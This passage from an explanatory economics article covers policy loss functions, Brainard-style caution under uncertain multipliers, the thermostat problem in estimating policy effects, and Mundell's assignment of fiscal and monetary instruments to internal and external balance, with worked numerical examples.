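A quadratic loss function penalizes misses equally in both directions, but few governments would regret unusually low unemployment as much as unusually high unemployment. Bock v. Wulfingen and Pauly (1977), in *An Optimization Approach in Multiple Target Problems Using Inequality Constraints*, considered this the most serious problem with the quadratic form. Theil offered the quadratic only as an approximation over the relevant range, and thought its form a relatively minor concern given how hard it is to formulate preferences at all.

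*Monetary Policy Loss Functions* supports him up to a point. It examines central banks that dislike missing their target on one side more than on the other, and finds that they set interest rates much like a bank with a quadratic loss and a shifted target. For example, suppose a government wants to raise demand by 2, weights squared shortfalls four times as heavily as squared overshoots, and faces a shock of plus or minus 1 with equal chances. It should aim for 2.6, as it would with a symmetric loss and a target of 2.6. But if the shock doubles to plus or minus 2, it should aim for 3.2. The shifted quadratic works only while uncertainty stays about the same, so an economist who fitted it in calm years would give bad advice in a crisis.

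It is also unclear whose preferences the function should express. *How can the preferences of policy makers be operationalised in optimum control*, a study of Slovenian fiscal policy, uses those of the politicians who make policy, whether or not their motives are selfish. Such a function can help predict or assist a government's decisions, but a policy that minimises the loss it measures need not be good for the country.

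Politicians also disagree with one another. Theil proposed adding up the loss functions of a committee's members, with coefficients chosen to treat the members as symmetrically as possible. The choice of coefficients can reverse the resulting policy. Suppose three ministers put weights of 0, 1 and 20 on the external balance, and each puts 1 on demand. Adding their functions unscaled gives the external balance a combined weight of 7, relative to 1 on demand, and the government slightly raises its surplus. If each minister's weights are first scaled to sum to 1, the government cuts its surplus by 1.58. Ministers who expect the unscaled method have an incentive to exaggerate their weights.

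Majority voting would avoid this in the example. Each minister's loss rises steadily as the surplus moves away from that minister's preferred value, so the middle minister's choice of −1.56 would win a majority against any alternative. With several instruments, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids all such difficulties. Meulendijks regarded Theil's method as a second-best answer that a committee would have to recalculate for each situation from honest, up-to-date interviews.

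The most damaging practical complaint is that economists can adjust the weights until the computer produces a policy they already like. Bock v. Wulfingen and Pauly noted that results tend to be sensitive to the weights and that politicians are unlikely to be able to state them, which makes the exercise somewhat arbitrary. They proposed that the politician instead name the worst tolerable value of each target and rank these limits by importance. The computer then meets the limits in order, and when it cannot meet one, it finds the nearest possible value.

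Suppose the government in the example insists first that demand rise by at least 1.5, and then that the external balance worsen by no more than 0.2. Fiscal policy alone cannot achieve both, and the smallest deterioration that still meets the demand target is 0.45. A minister may find these limits easier to discuss than a weight of 5. But a strict ranking also implies a strong preference, since the government would accept any deterioration in the external balance to protect the last 0.1 of demand. Ministers can revise the limits after seeing the result, and an economist can use weights in the same way, by showing them the whole table of outcomes and letting them pick a row.

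## Instruments whose effects are uncertain

Certainty equivalence lets a policymaker ignore uncertainty about the forecast if the multipliers in R are certain. In practice, economists have to estimate them, often with large errors. A government with as many instruments as targets then can't count on hitting every target, and a spare instrument becomes more valuable because it reduces the damage from errors in estimating the other instruments' effects.

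### Doing less than the full correction

The American economist William Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out how doubts about an instrument's effect should change its use. Take one target, one instrument and a wanted change of b. Each unit of the instrument, u, moves the target by r. The policymaker has to choose u knowing only that r averages r̄, with a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of σ. The average squared miss is:

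average L = (r̄u − b)² + σ²u²

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the extra variation that the policy itself causes, and it grows with the square of the instrument setting. Setting the slope to zero gives:

u = r̄b / (r̄² + σ²)

If the average effect is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the best setting is 0.8 of the full correction. With b equal to 1, the average loss is then 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.2, compared with 1 for doing nothing and 0.25 for the full correction. Stopping at 0.8 instead of making the full correction adds 0.04 to the loss because the policy misses the target on average, but it removes 0.09 by reducing variation. When the standard deviation is as large as the average effect, the best setting is half the full correction.

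In *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, Bank of England staff Batini, Martin and Salmon (1999) apply this reasoning to interest rates and inflation. Because the bank closes only part of the gap at first, it has to change rates again in the next period, so its response starts smaller but lasts longer. They also describe work by Brian Sack, who found that a rule that left out uncertainty about the multipliers would have moved US interest rates more than the Federal Reserve did, and that allowing for this uncertainty made the best response somewhat smaller.

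The idea appealed to central bankers. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, described it as advice to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less", according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999). The Banque de France quotes similar advice from Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve. He compared policy to a medicine of unknown potency, best started at "a somewhat smaller dose".

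### Why spare instruments help

Under Tinbergen's rule, a government with one target needs one instrument. Brainard found that it should generally use every instrument it has. Suppose that it has several, each with an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the errors are unrelated. For a wanted change of 1, the best policies are:

| Instruments | Setting of each | Average total effect | Average loss |
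|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

With two instruments, the government uses each one less but comes closer to the full correction, because a strong effect from one often offsets an unexpectedly weak effect from the other. A second instrument helps even if its effect is less certain. If that effect has a standard deviation of 1, the best settings are 0.67 for the first instrument and 0.17 for the second, and the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

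Tobin compared using several instruments to the way investors spread their money over several assets. The benefit depends on how closely the instruments' errors are correlated. If the errors of two equally good instruments have a correlation of 0.5, the second reduces the loss only to 0.16, and if they are perfectly correlated, it does not help. Independence of errors differs from the linear independence in Tinbergen's rule. Fiscal and monetary policy are linearly dependent in Tobin's example, but if economists are unsure how strongly each policy affects demand, a government still gains by using both. If they are unsure how strongly demand affects inflation, both policies share the same error and the government gains nothing by combining them.

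With several targets, the best policy follows Theil's formula with a penalty for moving the instruments. The average effects, R̄, replace R, and the penalty matrix C now comes from the variances and covariances of the effects, weighted by the importance of each target. Uncertainty about an instrument's effects therefore acts like a penalty on moving it, and the government misses its targets even if R̄ has full rank.

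If k, the response of capital flows, were certain to be 0.5, the country with unemployment and a payments deficit could hit both targets by raising the interest rate by 3.2 points and cutting the budget surplus by 3.6. If k instead averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the best policy is to raise the interest rate by 2.5 points and cut the surplus by 3.2. Demand then rises by 1.91 instead of 2, and the external balance improves by 0.69 on average instead of 1.

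### Estimating effects, and the thermostat problem

Economists can estimate the multipliers by fitting each equation of a model separately and then solving the model. In 1968 Leonall Andersen and Jerry Jordan of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis instead fitted a single regression equation to past movements in national income, using only measures of fiscal and monetary policy. A later version of their equation gave a multiplier of about 5.5 for the money stock and only 0.05 for government purchases, which would mean that fiscal policy hardly mattered.

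In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature stays at 20 degrees. Someone who recorded only fuel use and indoor temperature would find no correlation between them, and might wrongly conclude that the furnace does not heat the house.

Goldfeld and Blinder (1972), in *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy*, worked out the size of this error. In the simplest case, a shock e hits the target, which otherwise stays at its desired value. The policymaker forecasts the shock as e + v, where v is the forecast error, and sets the instrument at −(e + v)/r to cancel it. The target then moves by −v, so an economist who looks at the target sees only the policymaker's forecast errors. If v is unrelated to e and has γ² times its variance, the regression gives:

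estimated effect = r × γ² / (1 + γ²)

If a policymaker's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the shocks, the instrument will seem to have 75 per cent of its true strength. At a correlation of 0.95 the figure is about 10 per cent, and it falls to zero as the forecasts become perfect. A low coefficient could therefore result from either a weak instrument or a skilful policymaker. Goldfeld and Blinder showed that the St. Louis results could have come from an economy with true multipliers of about 5.25 for money and 2 for government spending, if the fiscal authorities had been excellent forecasters and the Federal Reserve only fair ones. They did not believe this had happened, since many other explanations fitted the same numbers.

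They credited the basic point to earlier work by John Kareken and Robert Solow in 1963. The thermostat comparison is familiar from Milton Friedman's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), although he used it to praise the Federal Reserve's control of inflation. His figures illustrate the statistical problem. From 1988 to 1997, when each dollar was changing hands increasingly quickly, the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2 per cent a year. When the trend reversed, it let money grow by 7.5 per cent a year. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout, so a simple comparison of money growth and inflation would suggest that money has no effect on prices, the opposite of what Friedman believed.

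The same difficulty affects estimates of the Phillips curve, the relation by which inflation rises when output is high relative to the economy's potential. A central bank that wants to stabilise both inflation and output will aim for somewhat higher inflation when output is low. McLeay and Tenreyro (2019) point out in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* that this creates a negative correlation between inflation and output, which can hide the positive relation. They found a robust Phillips curve in American data after accounting for this effect.

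Active policy does not always bias the estimates. Goldfeld and Blinder proved that a government following Theil's or Brainard's formula causes no bias, because it sets its instruments using expectations formed before the shock arrives. Bias arises when policymakers respond to news about the shock within a single observation period, as a central bank can do several times in a quarter, or when they respond to information that the economist leaves out of the regression.

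Economists now usually look for policy shocks, which are changes in an instrument that were not responses to the state of the economy. Christina and David Romer, for example, used the Federal Reserve's internal records to separate such changes from its normal reactions. But a careful central bank will make few large moves of this kind, and estimates based on small, rare moves are noisy.

### Acting on noisy estimates

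Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, studied how a policymaker should use uncertain estimates of its instruments' effects. Their policymaker has K instruments, N targets and a quadratic loss, and its estimates of the effects have normally distributed errors. Each variable counts as a separate target in every period, so N can be large even for a central bank with few goals.

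Montiel Olea and colleagues compared three rules. Under the plug-in rule, common in applied work, the policymaker puts the estimates into the formula for the best policy as if they were exact. The second rule is to do nothing, leaving the instruments at their current settings. The third, the cautious rule, uses Brainard's formula but replaces the average effects with their estimates and puts the variances of the estimation errors in C. Montiel Olea and colleagues trace this rule to a 1962 work by Fisher, five years before Brainard's article.

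With one target and one instrument, the plug-in rule sets the instrument to the wanted change divided by the estimated effect. Suppose the true effect is 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.5, and the estimate turns out to be 0.1. A policymaker who wants a change of 1 then sets the instrument at 10 and overshoots by 9, for a squared loss of 81. The cautious rule gives a setting of 0.1/(0.1² + 0.5²), or 0.38, and the loss is also 0.38. Estimates closer to zero lead to larger plug-in settings, and such estimates are common enough to make the average loss infinite.

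The risk of a rule is its average loss over all possible estimation errors, for given true effects. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved that the plug-in rule has infinite risk whenever N equals K, as in Tinbergen's case, or K + 1, unless the instruments have no effect at all. With more targets the risk is finite, but it can be arbitrarily large if the errors in the estimates are closely related.

To compare rules without assuming anything about the true effects, they used the minimax criterion, which selects the rule whose highest risk, across all possible true effects, is lowest. Doing nothing produces the same loss whatever the true effects are. No rule can have a better worst case, because if the instruments have no effect, every rule produces that same loss.

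With one target, the cautious rule ties with doing nothing in the worst case and has lower risk in every other case. With two or more targets, doing nothing is the only minimax rule. Tobin's problem of high inflation combined with high unemployment shows why. Say that both need to fall by 1, and that raising the interest rate by u lowers inflation by θu but raises unemployment by θu. The loss is:

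L = (1 − θu)² + (1 + θu)² = 2 + 2θ²u²

If any change in the rate would make things worse, a policymaker who knew this would leave the rate alone. But one who relies on noisy estimates will sometimes believe that a change would help, so any rule that responds to the estimates does worse than inaction. To avoid this, the policymaker would need enough prior knowledge to rule out all effects close to the unhelpful ones.

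Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the cautious rule over doing nothing, which would waste good information whenever the instruments work. With one instrument, the rule's risk is at most 10.4 per cent above the minimax value, whatever the number of targets. They found this figure partly by numerical search, and proved a looser limit of 16.9 per cent. The guarantee weakens as instruments are added. For two instruments, the limit they proved is 86.6 per cent, although the true worst case may be lower.

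The cautious rule protects against random errors in the estimates, whose size the policymaker knows. It offers less protection against bias, which is error that would remain even after averaging the results of many repeated studies. Economists often accept a little bias to get much less noise. Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that someone who wants to limit the worst case should instead accept more noise to reduce bias. They prefer local projections, which estimate the effect at each future date directly, to vector autoregressions with few lags, which infer later effects from a short-run model of how the variables move together.

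### Interest rates since 1980

Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the three rules to US monetary policy, using official forecasts from 90 dates between 1980 and 2022. The 40 targets were unemployment and inflation in each of 20 quarters, and the only instrument was a one-off change in the policy rate. They estimated its effects from data for 1991 to 2019. With those estimates, the cautious rule multiplies every plug-in change by 0.706, so a one-point cut becomes about 0.7 points.

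To compare the rules where the true effects were known, they treated a model fitted to the same American data as the true economy, generated 10,000 artificial histories from it and estimated the effects afresh from each. The cautious rule gave the smaller loss only 49.8 per cent of the time, and the typical difference was close to zero. But in the worst 1 per cent of cases for the plug-in rule, its extra loss was several times the whole loss from doing nothing. On average, the cautious rule saved 10.2 per cent of the loss from doing nothing, which is equivalent to avoiding an inflation or unemployment gap of 0.47 percentage points for five years.

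The benefit is like that of insurance, so a central bank could follow the plug-in rule for years without noticing a problem. The size of the benefit depends on the artificial economy, in which the effects of interest rates never change and the rate can fall as far below zero as the formula requires. A real central bank might also refuse to make an absurdly large rate change, which would prevent some of the plug-in rule's worst results.

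Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They compared the plug-in rule with a Bayes rule, which minimises the average loss over all the effects that remain plausible given the data. In simulations based on US monetary policy, the Bayes rule had lower risk for 95.1 to 99.9 per cent of the sets of true effects they tried.

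Kitagawa and Martinalli then considered a policymaker at the start of 2006 choosing the path of the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy rate, for the next eight quarters. If the policymaker surprised the public each quarter, both rules gave much higher rates than the Federal Reserve actually set, though the Bayes path was smoother and more moderate. If the policymaker announced the path in advance, the Bayes rule again gave a moderate tightening, followed by easing, while the plug-in path changed shape and even direction. They doubt that a central bank could keep surprising people by such large amounts, so the levels of these paths matter less than how much steadier the Bayes advice was.

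The rank condition also applies to policy announcements. To choose all eight quarters of an announced path freely, a policymaker needs eight kinds of announcement with linearly independent effects on expected interest rates, and economists must be able to tell those effects apart in the data. Kitagawa and Martinalli could identify three, so a central bank may have more instruments in principle than it can use with any confidence.

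### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Blinder called Brainard's advice "extremely wise" but admitted that it does not hold in every model. Brainard himself gave exceptions, which arise when an instrument's effect is related to the shocks it has to offset. If tax cuts raise demand most when demand is unexpectedly weak, for example, a larger cut provides extra help when the government needs it. In the one-instrument example, if the shock has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.8 with the instrument's effect, the best setting becomes (1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1)/1.25, or 1.12, which is more than the full correction.

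Doubts about the economy can also matter more than doubts about the instrument. Batini and colleagues describe work by Thomas Sargent, who looked for the interest-rate rule whose worst outcome would be least bad when nobody knows how long shocks will last. In a model of an open economy, this rule could be more aggressive than the rule for a central bank without such doubts, because the main danger was that inflation would persist. Alexei Onatski and James Stock also found mostly aggressive rules.

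Sargent and Montiel Olea and colleagues both guard against the worst case, but they can give opposite advice because they consider different worst cases. A central bank that trusts its instrument but fears lasting inflation should act early and strongly, while one that doubts whether its instrument works has reason to hold back. Poor data usually favour holding back too. Batini and colleagues cite studies in which the best response of interest rates to output and inflation was markedly smaller once the researchers allowed for measurement error.

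Caution also limits what a policymaker can learn about an instrument. Kitagawa and Martinalli note that when a policymaker acts repeatedly, each intervention changes what can later be learned from the data about its effects. A central bank unsure whether dollar purchases move its currency could learn more from a large purchase than from a small one. To avoid the thermostat problem, though, it would have to make some purchases when the currency did not require them, and accept missing its target by more now to get a better estimate later.

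## Which instrument should serve which target

In most countries the finance ministry controls the budget and the central bank controls the interest rate, and neither can give the other orders. If the rank condition holds, some pair of settings hits both targets, but the two agencies may have to find it by adjusting their own instruments and watching what happens. Whether they find it depends on which agency is responsible for which target. Economists call this choice an assignment. It gives each instrument, or the agency that holds it, one target.

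According to *On the Origins of the Fleming-Mundell Model* (Boughton 2003), Mundell introduced a principle for assigning instruments to targets in a 1960 article. His 1962 paper applied it to fiscal and monetary policy.

### Mundell's two lines

The 1962 paper assumes a fixed exchange rate. On Mundell's graph of the interest rate and the budget surplus, the internal-balance and external-balance lines both slope downwards. Raising either instrument reduces demand and improves the external balance, so staying on either line means lowering one instrument when the other rises.

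The slopes differ because capital flows respond to the interest rate. In the running example, that response, k, is 0.5, and the economy starts where the lines cross. If the central bank raises the interest rate by one point, demand falls by 0.5, and the ministry can restore it by lowering the budget surplus by 0.5. Imports then return to their starting level, but the higher rate still attracts foreign capital worth 0.5 per cent of national income. To offset that inflow with extra imports, the ministry has to lower the surplus by another 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. So for each extra point on the interest rate, the surplus falls by 0.5 along the internal line and by 2.17 along the external line.

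The lines divide the graph into four areas. In a country with unemployment and a payments deficit, the interest rate is always too low and the budget surplus too high. In a country with inflation and a payments surplus, the interest rate is always too high and the budget surplus too low. Mundell noted that governments could use this information even if they did not want to pair instruments with targets.

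The other two areas give less guidance. In the earlier example, the country with unemployment and a payments surplus had to cut its interest rate by 0.8 points. If it wanted to reduce its external balance by 0.3 instead of 1, it would have to raise the rate by 0.6 points.

### Taking turns

Mundell compared two assignments. In one, the central bank uses the interest rate for the external balance and the ministry uses the budget for demand. In the other, they swap targets.

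Mundell began with a country that has full employment and a payments deficit. Suppose fiscal policy is assigned to the balance of payments and monetary policy to employment. The finance ministry raises the budget surplus until the payments deficit disappears, which causes unemployment. The central bank then cuts the interest rate to restore full employment. Demand and imports return to their original levels, but the lower rate attracts less foreign capital, so the payments deficit is larger than it was at the start, and it grows with each further round.

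If the central bank is responsible for the external balance instead, it raises the interest rate to close the external deficit, and the ministry lowers the budget surplus to restore full employment. The external deficit returns as imports recover, but it is smaller than before because the higher interest rate still attracts capital.

In the running example, the country wants to raise demand by 2 and improve its external balance by 1. Suppose that the central bank moves first in each round, and that each agency moves just far enough to hit its own target given the other's latest setting. With the interest rate aimed at the external balance, the results are:

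| After round | Change in interest rate (points) | Change in budget surplus | Change in demand | Change in external balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.54 | −2.77 | +2.00 | +0.17 |
| 2 | +2.82 | −3.41 | +2.00 | +0.81 |
| 3 | +3.11 | −3.56 | +2.00 | +0.96 |
| 4 | +3.18 | −3.59 | +2.00 | +0.99 |
| Solution | +3.20 | −3.60 | +2.00 | +1.00 |

With the targets swapped, the central bank first cuts the interest rate by 4 points to raise demand. This drives capital out, and the ministry has to raise the budget surplus by 12 per cent of national income to reach the external target. Demand is then 10 per cent of national income below its starting level, instead of 2 per cent above it as intended. In the second round, the interest rate would have to be 28 points below its starting level and the surplus 64 per cent of national income above its own. No government would get that far, but the first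 round alone would cause a depression.

The speed of both processes follows from the multiplier matrix:

| Effect on | Budget surplus, up 1 | Interest rate, up 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −1 | −0.5 |
| External balance | +0.3 | +0.65 |

Suppose the surplus is above its solution value by an amount δ. A central bank that aims at the external balance then sets its rate too low by (0.3/0.65)δ. A rate that is too low by that amount makes demand too high, so the ministry sets the surplus too high by half as much. The new error is:

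δ′ = (0.5 × 0.3)/(1 × 0.65) × δ = 0.23δ

The top of the fraction is the product of each instrument's effect on the other agency's target, and the bottom is the product of each instrument's effect on its own. Swapping the targets inverts the fraction, so each round multiplies the error by 0.65/0.15, or 4.33, which is also the ratio of the two slopes, 2.17 to 0.5. With two instruments and two targets, turn-taking therefore converges under one assignment and diverges under the other, unless the two products are equal in size.

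For other values of k the factors are 0.15/(0.15 + k) and (0.15 + k)/0.15, and both approach 1 as capital becomes less mobile:

| Response of capital flows (k) | Share of error left each round, interest rate for external balance | Factor by which error grows each round, targets swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 4.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When k is small, the choice of assignment matters less, but even the better assignment is slow. To remove 90 per cent of the error, the agencies need two rounds when k is 0.5, about eight when it is 0.05, and 36 when it is 0.01. If the ministry changes its budget once a year, the last case takes 36 years.

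When k is zero, no combination of interest rate and surplus meets the targets in the example, and the agencies never stop adjusting their instruments. If the interest rate is assigned to the external balance, each round raises the rate by 10.7 points and lowers the surplus by 5.3. If the assignments are swapped, each round lowers the rate and raises the surplus by the same amounts.

Mundell had the agencies take turns only to make the argument easier to follow. If both agencies instead adjust continuously, each in proportion to how far it is from its own target, the first assignment in the example still converges and the swapped one still diverges, however fast each agency adjusts.

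Lapan and Enders (1978), in *Lags and the Assignment Problem*, put Mundell's model into discrete time and showed that his principle can't guarantee stability when agencies act at intervals. Suppose both agencies in the example act once a year, at the same moment, and each changes its instrument 1.5 times as much as it would need to if the other left its own unchanged. Because they react too strongly, the errors can change sign every year and grow by about 22 per cent each time, even with the better assignment.

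### Relative influence

Mundell named his rule the principle of effective market classification. Under this rule, a government should use each instrument for the target that the instrument affects most. The French summary published with the paper is more exact, referring to the target on which the instrument has the strongest *relative* influence.

The difference matters when k is 0.05. Raising the interest rate by one point then improves the external balance by 0.2, and raising the budget surplus by one point improves it by 0.3. The budget has the larger effect on both targets, but it cannot serve both. Per unit of demand lost, the interest rate improves the external balance by 0.4 and the budget by only 0.3, so the interest rate should still serve the external balance. Economists use the same reasoning, called comparative advantage, to explain why a country imports goods that it could make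 more efficiently than its trading partners. Using relative effects also avoids comparing a point on the interest rate with a per cent of national income, which are not comparable amounts of policy.

Mundell limited his conclusion to countries where this comparison favours the interest rate, and there could be exceptions. Suppose a higher interest rate attracts little capital and mainly reduces house-building, which uses few imports. If a one-point rise lowers demand by 0.5 and improves the external balance by 0.1, the improvement is 0.2 per unit of demand lost, less than the budget's 0.3. The usual assignment would then multiply the error by 1.5 each round, and swapping the instruments would make it converge.

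The same solution exists under both assignments, so Tinbergen's rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Mundell's own principle concerns whether the agencies move towards that solution, and he therefore called it a "necessary companion" to Tinbergen's.

With three or more targets, comparing ratios two at a time may not be enough to assign the instruments. Turn-taking is sure to converge if, with suitable units for the instruments, each target's assigned instrument has a larger effect on it than all the other instruments combined. The example meets this condition, since the budget's effect on demand is 1 against 0.5 for the interest rate, and the interest rate's effect on the external balance is 0.65 against 0.3 for the budget.

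### Why pair instruments and targets at all

A government that knows R and d can solve the two equations for both settings immediately, without adjusting them in rounds, so assigning each instrument to a target seems roundabout.

One defence is that governments do not know the equations. Enders and Lapan (1979), in *The Assignment Problem and the Speed of Adjustment*, describe Mundell's basic problem as how to reach both targets when the economy's parameters are unknown. Suppose everyone believes that k is 0.8 when it is 0.5. A government that solves the equations once will raise the interest rate by 2 points and lower the surplus by 3. Demand rises by 2 as planned, but the external balance improves by only 0.4. A central bank with the same wrong belief eventually reaches the target if it keeps adjusting its rate to the observed gap, because each round leaves only about 0.47 of the previous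 error.

That comparison is unfair to the joint solution, because the government could also look at the new gap and solve both equations again. Even with the same wrong k, each round would leave only 0.38 of the error, so the error would shrink faster than it does when the two agencies act separately. The errors shrink because policy responds to observed results, and a government can respond that way with or without assigning each instrument to a target.

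An assignment reduces how much each agency has to know. The central bank needs to know the external balance and have a rough idea of how the interest rate affects it, but it doesn't need a budget forecast or a view on unemployment. A full solution can require much more. Aoki and Canzoneri (1977), in *Macroeconomic Policy in a Dynamic Two Country Model*, show that a government in their model of two trading countries can calculate the right settings only if it knows the future course of everything it does not control, including the other government's policies. It may therefore have little chance of finding the settings that would hit its targets, even if they exist.

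Aoki and Canzoneri suggested using decoupling, a method from control engineering, to design assignments. Decoupling combines instruments into packages that each move only one target. In the running example, raising the interest rate by 2 points and lowering the surplus by 1 improves the external balance by 1 and leaves demand unchanged. Raising the rate by 0.6 points and lowering the surplus by 1.3 raises demand by 1 and leaves the external balance unchanged. If a separate agency controlled each package, both could hit their targets in a single round. But this requires accurate multipliers, and each agency would have to move both the budget and the interest rate, which few parliaments would allow a central bank to do. Aoki and Canzoneri returned to assignment in dynamic models in *Sufficient conditions for control of target variables and assignment of instruments* (1979).

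The division of power between agencies is therefore a stronger reason for assignment than ignorance of the model. But agencies usually care about more than one target. In *Decentralized Stabilization Policies*, Finn Kydland (1976) argued that American fiscal and monetary authorities both care about output and the balance of payments, but give them different weights. In his small model of the US economy, each authority also dislikes large changes in the instruments and correctly expects what the other will do.

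Kydland first gave the Federal Reserve the greater concern for the balance of payments, as Mundell's principle suggests, and then swapped the two authorities' weights on the targets. After the swap, the economy still moved towards its targets, but more slowly. When he added random shocks, the swap raised the variance of output from 1.26 to 2.82 times the variance of the shocks to output, while the balance of payments remained almost as stable as before. A poor assignment made output less stable in this model but did not drive the economy ever further from its targets, as Mundell had described. This is probably partly because an authority with some concern for both targets has less reason to sacrifice one for the other.

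Assignment can also make an agency accountable, because a parliament that gives the central bank one target can check whether the bank hit it. New Zealand went unusually far by allowing its government to dismiss the central bank's governor if inflation left its target band without a satisfactory explanation.

However, the agency may deserve little of the blame or credit. In the first round of the example, the central bank improves the external balance by exactly 1, as its assignment requires, but the ministry's move then cuts the improvement to 0.17. Anyone judging the central bank at the end of the round would conclude that it had missed its target by 0.83.

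In *Instrument-Based vs Target-Based Rules*, Halac and Yared compare judging an agency by whether it hits its target with judging it by how it sets its instrument. In their model, a government oversees an agency that is better informed but biased, for example towards low interest rates. Rules based on the target work better only if the agency's information is precise enough. Otherwise, too many misses come from bad luck, and the government does better to limit how the agency can use its instrument.

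### Objections to the 1962 assignment

The most common criticism concerns how capital responds to interest rates. Mundell's model treats the response as a flow, so a permanently higher rate brings in new money every year. Wood (1975), in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy for Internal and External Balance*, describes the alternative view that investors respond to a higher rate by moving some of their wealth once. The inflow then stops, and the central bank has to raise the rate again to attract more. Enders and Lapan, in *Portfolio Balance and the Assignment Problem in an Interdependent World*, likewise contrast Mundell's sustainable flows with portfolio theory, in which investors want to hold a certain stock of each asset.

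The country in the running example needs a capital inflow of 1.6 per cent of national income every year. If each 3.2-point rise in the interest rate attracts that amount only once, the rate has to rise by 3.2 points every year. After five years it is 16 points higher, and the surplus has to be 10 per cent of national income lower to keep demand at its target. The country also owes more interest to foreigners each year, which worsens its external balance. If the interest rate stays constant, k is in effect zero after the first year, and the matrix has rank one.

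Mundell had anticipated part of this. In a footnote he accepted that foreign debt, as well as capital flows, might respond to the interest rate, but argued that this would change only the size of the policies required, not the assignment. That defence works for a country with a temporary deficit, but not for one that needs foreign capital indefinitely, because the required policies then grow without limit. Mundell also conceded that his method might be desirable only in the short run if a country cares about the composition of its balance of payments.

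The policy may be a bad idea even where it works. Wood reports that Harry Johnson and John Williamson objected that it makes the split of investment between home and abroad depend on the short-term needs of the balance of payments, and that it distorts the division of home spending between consumption and investment. If each point on the interest rate lowers investment by 0.4 per cent of national income, as in the earlier policy-mix example, a 3.2-point rise lowers it by 1.3 per cent of national income. A government that wants to avoid this fall has a third target and needs a third instrument.

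The assignment also depends on the exchange rate being fixed. Boughton notes that Mundell's 1960 article had already shown that the right target for monetary policy depends on whether the currency is fixed or floating. Suppose the country in the example lets its currency float, so that the exchange rate always keeps payments in balance. Each 1 per cent fall in the currency raises demand by 0.2 and improves the external balance by 0.34, as before. A higher interest rate now also pushes the currency up, which reduces demand further:

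| Effect on demand | Fixed exchange rate | Floating exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, up 1 point | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Budget surplus, up 1 | −1.00 | −1.18 |

A floating exchange rate makes the interest rate 76 per cent more powerful and the budget 18 per cent more powerful. This agrees with Mundell's later finding, summarised by Boughton, that both policies, especially monetary policy, affect demand more under floating rates. Because the exchange rate adjusts to maintain external balance, the central bank can use the interest rate for domestic goals, so Mundell's 1962 advice does not suit most rich countries today.

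Mundell's advice may not have suited the United States in 1962 either. Boyer and Young (2005), in *Mundell's International Economics*, relay his claim that President Kennedy changed his mix of policies to match the paper's advice. They point out that the model assumes a small country, which the United States was not. A large country's policies affect incomes and interest rates abroad, which in turn affect the country itself. Mundell wrote the paper in a single week in 1961 as a new employee of the IMF, and forty years later he said that he had considered it "trash" all along. The algebra still follows from the assumptions, but he evidently did not regard the paper as a full account of how to run an economy.

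### Interest rates and financial stability

Central banks face a similar choice today. Low interest rates can encourage households and firms to borrow heavily, which makes a financial crisis more likely. Central banks disagree about whether to raise rates to restrain this borrowing, a policy known as leaning against the wind, or to use rates to control inflation and leave financial stability to bank regulation.

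The Bank of England has separated the two tasks since 2013. One committee sets the interest rate to meet a 2 per cent inflation target, and another can require banks to hold more capital, the shareholder funding that absorbs losses. In 2018, Norway's government instead told its central bank that monetary policy should also help counteract the build-up of financial imbalances. The Federal Reserve is in between. Its August 2025 statement of goals sets targets only for employment and inflation, but lists risks to the financial system among those the Fed considers when it sets interest rates.

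Mundell's principle favours separation if capital requirements affect lending much more than they affect inflation. Suppose the effects are as follows, with growth in lending as a rough measure of financial risk:

| Effect on | Interest rate, up 1 point | Capital requirement, up 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (points) | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Growth in lending (points) | −0.8 | −2 |

If the central bank aims its interest rate at inflation, the regulator aims the capital requirement at lending, and they adjust in turn, each round leaves (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 2), or 8 per cent, of the error. If they swap targets, each round multiplies the error by 12.5. To slow lending by 4 points without changing inflation, the two agencies would have to raise the capital requirement by 2.2 points and cut the interest rate by 0.4. Slowing lending by the same amount with the interest rate alone would take a 5-point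 rise, which would also lower inflation by 2.5 points.

Supporters of leaning against the wind reply that some lending escapes regulation. When banks have to hold more capital, borrowers turn to investment funds and other lenders that the rules do not cover. Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in 2013 that monetary policy has the advantage that it "gets in all of the cracks".

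Leakage does not change which instrument should serve which target if the capital requirement affects inflation only through lending. Suppose leakage removes four-fifths of the requirement's effect on lending. Its effect on inflation also falls by four-fifths, so the ratio between the two effects stays the same. Each round still leaves 8 per cent of the error, and the interest rate should still serve inflation. For the assignment to reverse, the requirement's effect on lending would have to fall below 1.6 times its effect on inflation, compared with 20 times in the example.

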